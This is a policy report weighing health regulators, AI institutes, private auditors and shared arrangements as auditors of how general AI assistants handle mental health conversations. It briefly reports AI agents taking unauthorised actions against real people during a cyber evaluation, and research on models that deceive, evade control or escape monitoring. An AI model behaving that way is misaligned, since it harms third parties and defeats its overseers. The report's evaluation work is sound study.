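AISI has the most experience of testing. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems since 2023, sometimes with access before release. It has also published tools for several problems an audit of mental health conversations would face. One checks how reliable AI models are as judges. Another is a statistical model for results that depend on each other, such as those from repeated conversations with the same simulated patient. A third, released this year, keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they have settled, which could spare clinicians a good deal of reading.

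That experience is limited because AISI usually tests models through the API, and the version it receives may have different safeguards from the public one. The trends report also doesn't name the models or companies behind its results. That is reasonable in a report about general progress, but a mental health audit would be of little use to the public without naming the assistant that failed. AISI does name products in some other work, such as its tests of GPT-5.5's hacking ability.

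Most of AISI's work concerns security. It published about 40 posts on its website between February and October 2026, and labelled two of them "Human Influence". One covered how the phrasing of a question affects how much a chatbot flatters the user, and the other whether a chatbot admits to being an AI when asked. Most of the rest were about hacking, biology, models that evade control, or AISI's own tools and partnerships. Counting posts is a crude way to measure AISI's work, because it also publishes papers elsewhere, including its most relevant work on emotional reliance.

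### What AISI has found about emotional reliance

AISI runs randomised trials with members of the public, which few other testers of general assistants do. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, the study that found no benefit to users' psychosocial health, came from researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford. They made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation each.

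*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports that people at first found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the difference fell to four points by the twentieth conversation. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version felt six points sadder when conversations ended, and they finished with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

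The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version is combined with personal conversations. The first estimate is statistically weak, because its *P* value of .025 comes from a one-sided test, and the second is firmer. The pattern is based on trends in people's weekly and daily ratings, not a clinical diagnosis, so neither estimate is a rate of addiction.

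Conversations about personal matters also left people in very slightly worse emotional health than conversations about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed personal matters for a month were no worse off, while those who discussed politics were a little better off. The researchers suggest that personal conversations may be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. That explanation is tentative because they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

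The most useful result for an auditor may be that moderate warmth in an assistant produced more attachment than either coldness or extreme warmth. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had become warmer, with the typical 2025 model approaching the level that produced the most attachment. A scripted test of suicide responses would not detect this.

The trial still isn't an audit of a product, because no company sells the adjusted Llama model and the participants were ordinary adults, not people in a crisis. It was also slow. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the paper didn't appear until December 2025. AISI may run scripted tests much faster than a health regulator, but neither can make a month-long trial keep up with new models.

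In AISI's survey of the same 2,028 people, 68% of those who had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year had used a general assistant, and 5% had used a dedicated companion product. That means roughly 22% of all UK adults used general assistants in this way, close to the quarter implied by the poll for Mental Health UK. An auditor that covered only companion apps would miss most people who use AI for emotional support or company.

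AISI also studied a Reddit community for Character.AI users, which has more than two million members. During one outage, people posted at over 30 times the usual rate, and many described anxiety, low mood or restlessness. These were enthusiasts, and those who missed the service most were probably the most likely to post. Still, suspending an assistant overnight because it fails an audit could distress the people who rely on it most, so a regulator might do better to order a return to an earlier version.

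AISI also funds outside research on companion apps. Abeba Birhane's group at Trinity College Dublin is using an AISI grant to examine how the apps' design affects dependence and emotional safety.

### What AISI has found about persuasion

An assistant that is good at changing people's minds could persuade someone to see a doctor or to stop taking their medication. AISI has studied this ability mainly in politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which AISI says appeared in *Science* that December, compares people's views before and after they discussed political issues with different models. Larger models changed people's views more, but training a model to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

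The effect outside the laboratory may be smaller. In another AISI study, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as people who used a search engine. Personal advice may work differently from politics, since people who ask for advice usually want to be told what to do. But users don't accept everything. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment on moral advice in which few people adopted advice that came with poor reasons.

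None of this research measured whether an assistant can talk someone out of treatment for bipolar disorder. The method could test this, but ethics committees would probably not allow researchers to randomly assign patients to a chatbot that might have that effect. AISI could study less dangerous decisions, such as whether people with mild low mood follow advice to contact a GP.

CAISI and the AI Office are better known for other work. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading American models. The AI Office mainly writes guidance and enforces the AI Act.

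### The case for and against AI institutes

The best argument for AI institutes is that they don't have to decide what a product is for. AISI can test Claude's replies to suicidal users without suggesting that Anthropic sells a medical device, and Anthropic can cooperate without conceding that it sells one. An institute could also begin quickly because it already has working relationships with the companies and the software to run thousands of conversations, and clinicians have written suitable criteria for tests such as VERA-MH.

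If mental health audits rely on companies' agreement, companies could refuse them, and the audits could also endanger AISI's main work. That work requires companies to let AISI test whether their models can help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers. If AISI also published how often each company's assistant mishandled mania, a company facing lawsuits might restrict its access for all testing. AISI would then have to weigh better mental health audits against its main work. A law that guaranteed access would remove most of this conflict.

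AISI is also closer to ministers than an auditor should be. It is part of the department responsible for encouraging AI investment, and in 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus. It also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, two of the companies it would audit. The MHRA faces similar pressures, since it is an agency of the health department and earns fees from industry, but device law gives it duties it must carry out even when a company objects.

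The AI institutes' lack of clinical experience is easier to fix. AISI's trials used standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety and loneliness, so its researchers know how to measure distress, though treating it takes different skills. AISI could hire psychiatrists or ask NICE for help, and the AI Office can already appoint outside experts. Technical skill doesn't guarantee a safe test. This year AISI disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken unauthorised action "directed at real people and organisations". Simulated conversations about depression carry much less risk, but an audit that used real patients' chats would need strict safeguards whoever ran it.

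### Who supports which option

Most of those who have asked for tighter control want it to come from health regulators. They include Martin and Peile, Gilbert and colleagues, and several speakers at the FDA's 2025 meeting. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association called on US policymakers to close gaps in the FDA's oversight and to set evidence-based standards for each kind of digital tool. These proposals ask for regulation, but none goes as far as asking the FDA to run an audit.

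The British professional bodies have been less specific. In its response to the MHRA, BACP called for transparency about which AI tools are regulated, clearly shared liability and strong monitoring after release, but it did not say who should audit general assistants. It cited a survey in which 28% of therapists had noticed clients getting unhelpful advice from tools such as ChatGPT. Among therapists who work with children and young people, 19% reported harmful advice. These are percentages of therapists, not clients, and therapists are more likely to hear about advice that went wrong. The British Psychological Society has said that AI should not replace human care, but this leaves open who should test it.

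Responses to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) give some support to adapting the existing system. Most healthcare professionals, providers and companies said the rules needed significant reform but not a complete overhaul, while patients and the public were split almost evenly between significant reform (34%) and a complete overhaul (35%). Respondents also complained of duplication and fragmented oversight. However, the questions covered AI in healthcare generally, and many of the respondents' proposals assume that a clinician checks what the AI produces, which doesn't happen when someone asks Gemini about their panic attacks.

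The Commission's own position also needs some caution. It is an independent group with no statutory powers, but its task was to advise the MHRA, which provided its secretariat, and the agency's chief executive chaired one of its working groups. Given that task, it was likely to recommend improving the MHRA and less likely to ask whether another body should do part of the MHRA's job.

The government's announcement of October 2026 commits the MHRA to reforming the rules for AI devices but doesn't propose that the agency audit products outside device law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's proposals to the FDA likewise concern only devices. OpenAI and Anthropic let AI institutes test their models, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to a published mental health audit.

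None of these groups has proposed that AISI or CAISI own a mental health audit. The case for either institute is an inference from what it can do and whom it can reach. That inference may be right, but it has had less public scrutiny than the case for health regulators.

### Choosing between them

In the EU, the AI Office is the better choice. It has legal powers, it already supervises ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and it doesn't have to show that they have a medical purpose. It would need psychiatrists and a clinical standard to enforce, which legislators would have to provide. Both changes seem easier than getting 27 national device authorities to agree that general assistants are devices.

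The choice in the UK is closer. If the audit had to start next month without a new law, AISI could do it and the MHRA probably couldn't. But a permanent audit needs legislation, because AISI lacks the legal powers and the MHRA's remit is too narrow. If Parliament has to legislate anyway, the MHRA seems the better owner, with help from NICE. It could learn to test chatbots, and much of the software is free. AISI would find it harder to learn to decide how many bad replies to suicidal people are acceptable, and to defend that number to families and doctors.

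The same reasoning slightly favours the FDA over CAISI, but neither is likely to start auditing soon. The FDA has been relaxing its approach to wellness products, and CAISI has no power to require companies to submit to audits. Congress would have to assign the audits to one of them.

The table scores each body as a possible owner of audits for general assistants that are not medical devices. The legal power scores cover only products already within a body's remit, because the last three rows score reach separately.

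| Criterion | Health regulators | AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power, UK | Strong. The MHRA can demand information and suspend supply. NICE can't. | Weak. AISI relies on agreements. |
| Legal power, EU | Strong. National authorities can inspect companies and withdraw devices. | Strong. The AI Office can require access, impose fines and restrict models. |
| Legal power, US | Strong. The FDA can inspect manufacturers and order recalls. | Weak. CAISI relies on agreements. |
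| Clinical knowledge, UK | Strong. NICE judges psychological treatments and the MHRA investigates harm. | Partial. AISI runs psychological trials but doesn't judge treatments. |
| Clinical knowledge, EU | Strong. Expert panels and notified bodies assess clinical evidence. | Partial. The AI Office can appoint outside clinicians. |
| Clinical knowledge, US | Strong. The FDA has medical reviewers and expert committees. | Weak. CAISI's main work is on security and standards. |
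| Testing skill and model access, UK | Partial. The MHRA learns mainly from companies that join its Airlock. | Strong. AISI has studied over 30 systems, some before release. |
| Testing skill and model access, EU | Weak. Notified bodies examine what manufacturers submit. | Partial. The AI Office has a right of access but less testing experience. |
| Testing skill and model access, US | Partial. The FDA has reviewed many AI devices, but no chatbot for mental health. | Strong. CAISI tests advanced models with their makers' agreement. |
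| Independence, UK | Partial. The MHRA earns industry fees and belongs to the health department. | Weak. AISI needs companies' consent and sits in the department that promotes AI. |
| Independence, EU | Partial. The authorities are public, but manufacturers pay notified bodies. | Partial. The AI Office doesn't need consent, but it is part of the Commission. |
| Independence, US | Partial. The FDA earns industry fees and the president chooses its head. | Weak. CAISI needs companies' consent and belongs to the Commerce Department. |
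| Speed, UK | Weak. The MHRA will only begin consulting on which AI products are devices in 2027. | Strong for scripted tests, weaker for trials with people. |
| Speed, EU | Weak. Certification often takes more than a year. | Uncertain. The AI Office's power to fine model makers dates from August 2026. |
| Speed, US | Weak. A review can take longer than the gap between models. | Strong for scripted tests, if the company cooperates. |
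| Reach beyond devices, UK | Weak. The MHRA must first find a medical purpose. | Strong. AISI can test any model it can get. |
| Reach beyond devices, EU | Weak. Device law depends on the maker's stated purpose. | Strong. The AI Act covers assistants whatever their purpose. |
| Reach beyond devices, US | Weak. The FDA can consider known use, but must still show that the product is a device. | Strong. CAISI's testing doesn't depend on medical purpose. |

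## New bodies, private auditors and shared responsibility

Health regulators have too narrow a remit to audit general assistants, and outside the EU the AI institutes can't compel companies to cooperate. Legislators could create a new AI regulator, rely on private auditors, or divide the work among existing bodies.

### A new AI regulator

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

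Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to manage risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with requirements that depend on their size. The bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have written CAISI into law under a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper (2026). The latest version sets no binding federal safety standards.

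Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Mental health harm would probably fall outside the FRONTIER Act. The June draft targeted "catastrophic risk", which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage, defined much as in state law. California's definition covers models that help make weapons of mass destruction, carry out attacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The draft dropped the states' condition that the harm must come from a single incident, so a lawyer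 could try to add up suicides across many conversations, but a bad reply to a suicidal user isn't one of the listed causes.

The other two proposals are not much better suited to the problem. A user who takes an overdose after talking to a chatbot is probably not a "third party" under the SAFE AI Act, although someone attacked by a deluded user might be. Approval under the MONITOR Act could cover replies to people in distress, but only if the regulator chose to test them. Congress has mostly dealt with chatbots in separate bills. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major ones, including the GUARD Act, which as introduced would have kept minors away from AI companions.

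A new regulator is attractive because it could stop a model before anyone has used it, whatever purpose its maker claims for it. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants binding rules that still apply once a model is widely used, according to *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that also gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

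But a regulator that Congress creates to prevent catastrophes would choose its staff and plan its work for that purpose. If it had only one team free before a model's release, it would surely test whether the model can help someone build a weapon, not whether it detects mania. Congress could add mental health to the regulator's remit in a sentence, but that wouldn't make it a priority. A threshold based on computing power would also miss wellness apps that run on small models.

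In the UK, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes has twice introduced a bill, without government backing, to create an AI Authority. The Authority would look for gaps between existing regulators and accredit independent auditors to examine companies that develop or use AI. His bill suits this problem better than the American bills do, because general assistants fall into such a gap. The EU already has the AI Office. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to make it a separate body with its own legal personality, but the final AI Act left it inside the Commission.

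### Private auditors

Private organisations already check medical devices, hospitals and, more recently, AI companies' internal safety work. None of these arrangements exists to audit how a general-purpose chatbot responds to someone with depression.

Notified bodies come closest, because they assess clinical evidence. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, but the law sets what the body must check. A manufacturer must also disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused, so it can't quietly try one body after another. Even so, the system has failed badly. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had implanted the product in hundreds of thousands of women. EU law now requires unannounced inspections.

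The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that accredits most American hospitals, works on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In September 2025 they published guidance on how hospitals should govern, monitor and report problems with AI tools, and planned a voluntary certification based on it. Hospitals value accreditation because it can count as proof that they meet Medicare's conditions for payment. OpenAI's payments don't depend on ChatGPT being safe for patients, so a similar certificate would matter much less to the company. The guidance is also limited to tools that hospitals use, so it doesn't cover chatbots that people use at home.

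#### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest arrangements give outsiders access to information that public tests can't provide. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. The team's six members use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them. These terms are clearly better than those of an earlier METR review, described in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have blocked that review entirely, although it made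 no redactions.

Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to test its models and safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, so it has two commercial reasons not to upset Anthropic. Anthropic itself has written that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, and that pooled or government money would be better. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

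OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week pilot. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce can publish any refusals. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted report.

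| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the scope | Who may publish | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies | Manufacturer | Device law, based on the stated purpose | Certificates are public, but most of the assessment is confidential | Nobody, but the manufacturer can withdraw its application |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Hospital | The Joint Commission sets the standards | The Joint Commission publishes accreditation status, not its full findings | Nobody, but hospitals can decline AI certification |
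| METR at Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | METR, within the access Anthropic gives | METR | Nobody, but Anthropic decides on redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | The two companies, by contract | Accenture, with less freedom than METR | Depends on the contract |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | The two organisations; OpenAI decides on extra access | Transluce, but only about released models | Nobody, but OpenAI can request redactions |

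All four of OpenAI's assessors are working on whether models deceive or evade their developers and whether monitoring would catch it. Transluce could easily extend this work to mental health, since it has already run a large evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in distress. But the pilot's terms would still cause problems. If a new model handled mania badly in tests before release, Transluce could tell the board's committee but could not publish its results on a model that only OpenAI's staff used.

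Auditors would also face limits on publishing what employees tell them in interviews. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with a right to explain publicly what limited their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told an auditor that managers had ignored a warning about suicidal users, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified claim.

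OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

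#### Whether private auditors can be independent

Private auditors can start without waiting for a new law, and they can specialise. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could lower costs and improve tests, but if companies choose their own auditors, it could also reward the auditors who find the fewest problems.

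Good experimental evidence on this point comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each factory hired and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. An auditor chosen and paid by a chatbot company has the same incentive to please its client as one chosen and paid by a factory.

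Audits would also be cheap to fund independently. A full audit programme might need 144,000 conversations a year, which would cost about $160,000 to run at roughly $1.10 each. Reading them would take 22 clinicians, and if each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be about $4.6 million. That is roughly 2% of what Anthropic alone expects to spend each year on its partnership with Accenture. A small levy on the largest companies could pay for the audits, with a public body assigning the auditors.

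The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire a government-licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that, and to give it unredacted documents. The government could order extra audits after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. Licensing would make it harder to hire an incompetent auditor, but companies would still choose their own. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice argues that the audits would put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. For a mental health audit, the private records are the more serious worry because they would include users' chats. Auditors could mostly use simulated conversations and see real ones only with consent.

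An auditor can depend on a company for more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR's staff have such close social ties to AI companies that many would fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. The second objection is stronger, because an auditor can recruit people from outside the industry but can't give itself a legal right of access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science of measuring whether AI might escape human control is less advanced than talk of auditing suggests. Mental health audits have a firmer basis because clinicians can already describe many dangerous replies, although nobody has shown that test scores predict harm.

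### Dividing the work

Existing public bodies could instead share the job. A health regulator would set the clinical criteria, an AI institute would run the tests or check tests run by others, and a body with legal power over the product would enforce the result. This design has no prominent advocate, but American regulators have long shared work in a similar way. Under a 1971 agreement, the FTC handles most advertising for non-prescription medicines and the FDA handles their labels.

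Suppose the UK adopted this system and OpenAI had a new model ready. The MHRA and NICE would already have published what counts as a dangerous reply to someone who may be manic, such as praising a decision to stop lithium. They would also have set a limit of one such reply in 1,000 conversations. OpenAI would give the model to AISI a few weeks before release, and AISI would run 3,000 conversations, each with a different simulated user. Clinicians working for the MHRA would check the grading. The MHRA would publish the result, and Ofcom would act on it.

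If AISI found nine dangerous replies, the model would clearly fail, because the true rate would probably be between 0.14% and 0.57%. Four would be harder to interpret, because the observed rate of 0.13% is over the limit but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.04% to 0.34%. The model would then fail if OpenAI had to prove it was safe, but pass if the regulator had to prove it was dangerous. A sensible law would put the burden of proof on the company before release, when users still have the old model, and on the regulator afterwards, when people may already depend on the new one.

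#### The legal changes

The table shows one way to divide the work in each place.

| Task | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set clinical criteria | MHRA, with NICE | Medical device expert panels | FDA, with outside psychiatrists |
| Run or check tests | AISI | Testers appointed by the AI Office | CAISI |
| Enforce the result | Ofcom | AI Office | FTC |
| Main change needed | A new duty on assistants, and access rights for AISI | A clinical standard in the AI Act | Access rights for CAISI, and fines for a first failure |

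The UK would need an act of Parliament to let the MHRA set criteria for products that aren't devices, give AISI a right to test models and share the results, and give companies a duty that Ofcom could enforce. Ministers' power to extend the Online Safety Act is too narrow to create that duty. Parliament might resist. In 2022, after objections about free speech, the government dropped plans to make platforms deal with content that was legal but harmful to adults. Unlike those plans, which concerned what people post, this duty would concern the output of a company's own product.

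The EU has less to set up because the AI Office already has most of the powers it would need. Legislators would have to add a clinical standard to the AI Act. They would also have to extend the mandate of the European Medicines Agency's expert panels, because it covers devices. In the meantime, the Commission could ask companies to accept mental health tests in the Code of Practice. That would be quicker than changing the law, but a company could refuse to sign.

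In the US, Congress would have to let the FDA write criteria for products it doesn't regulate, give CAISI a right of access, and let the FTC fine a company the first time it fails. Courts would probably accept a duty to publish audit results more readily than a rule about what a chatbot may say to an adult. If Congress did nothing, California could add clinical criteria and an outside audit to its companion chatbot law. A federal law that blocked states from regulating how companies *develop* models, as the June draft would have done for three years, might still allow such an audit. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks states could more easily keep rules on how companies offer chatbots than rules that require changes to a model's training. An audit that forced a company to retrain its model could count as either kind of rule.

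#### When the bodies disagree

The three bodies could easily disagree. AISI might think the simulated users too unrealistic to support a verdict, or Ofcom might think the MHRA's limit too strict to enforce. Legislators should settle in advance which body makes the final decision on each question. The MHRA would decide whether a reply is clinically acceptable, AISI whether the test measured this reliably, and Ofcom what the company must do about it. Ofcom could then choose between fining the company and making it return to an earlier model, but it could not declare the reply safe. If Ofcom chose to do nothing, it would have to publish its reasons within, say, 14 days.

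The company would need a right of appeal. In the UK, the Upper Tribunal already hears appeals against Ofcom's online safety decisions. EU courts can review the AI Office's decisions, and US federal courts can review the FTC's.

#### Duplication, accountability and precedent

Companies would have reason to complain of duplication. If ChatGPT Health became a medical device in the UK, OpenAI could face both a device assessment and an audit of much the same conversations. The MHRA could reduce this duplication by accepting the audit as part of its evidence. AISI and CAISI have already tested a model together, and the UK, EU and US could also share test runs. They would still need local checks, because crisis services differ between countries and an assistant that responds well in English may do worse in Polish.

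Unclear accountability is a more serious problem. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, found that responsibility for building safety was too fragmented and recommended a single construction regulator. Shared audits could fail in the same way, with each body assuming that another was dealing with a warning. The government accepted the case for one regulator but decided in 2025 that the regulator should not also test and certify products, because that would be a conflict of interest. The same compromise would work for audits. In the UK, AISI would do the testing and the MHRA alone would be responsible to Parliament for the result, so families would know where to send complaints.

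Opponents can also object that regulators in other fields would want audits too. People ask the same assistants about evictions, pensions and homework, so regulators of law, finance and education could each demand their own. If each regulator ran a separate system, a company might spend more time on audits than on fixing the problems they found. Sharing the work would reduce this burden, because the AI institute could use the same access and software for every field, and each regulator would only have to supply criteria and experts.

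The case for an audit is strongest in fields where a wrong answer can do serious harm that is hard to reverse and users can't easily notice the error. Mental health is one such field, and so is some financial and legal advice, such as whether to give up a guaranteed pension or ignore a court deadline. Homework help mostly doesn't need an audit, because teachers see many of the mistakes and students can usually correct them.
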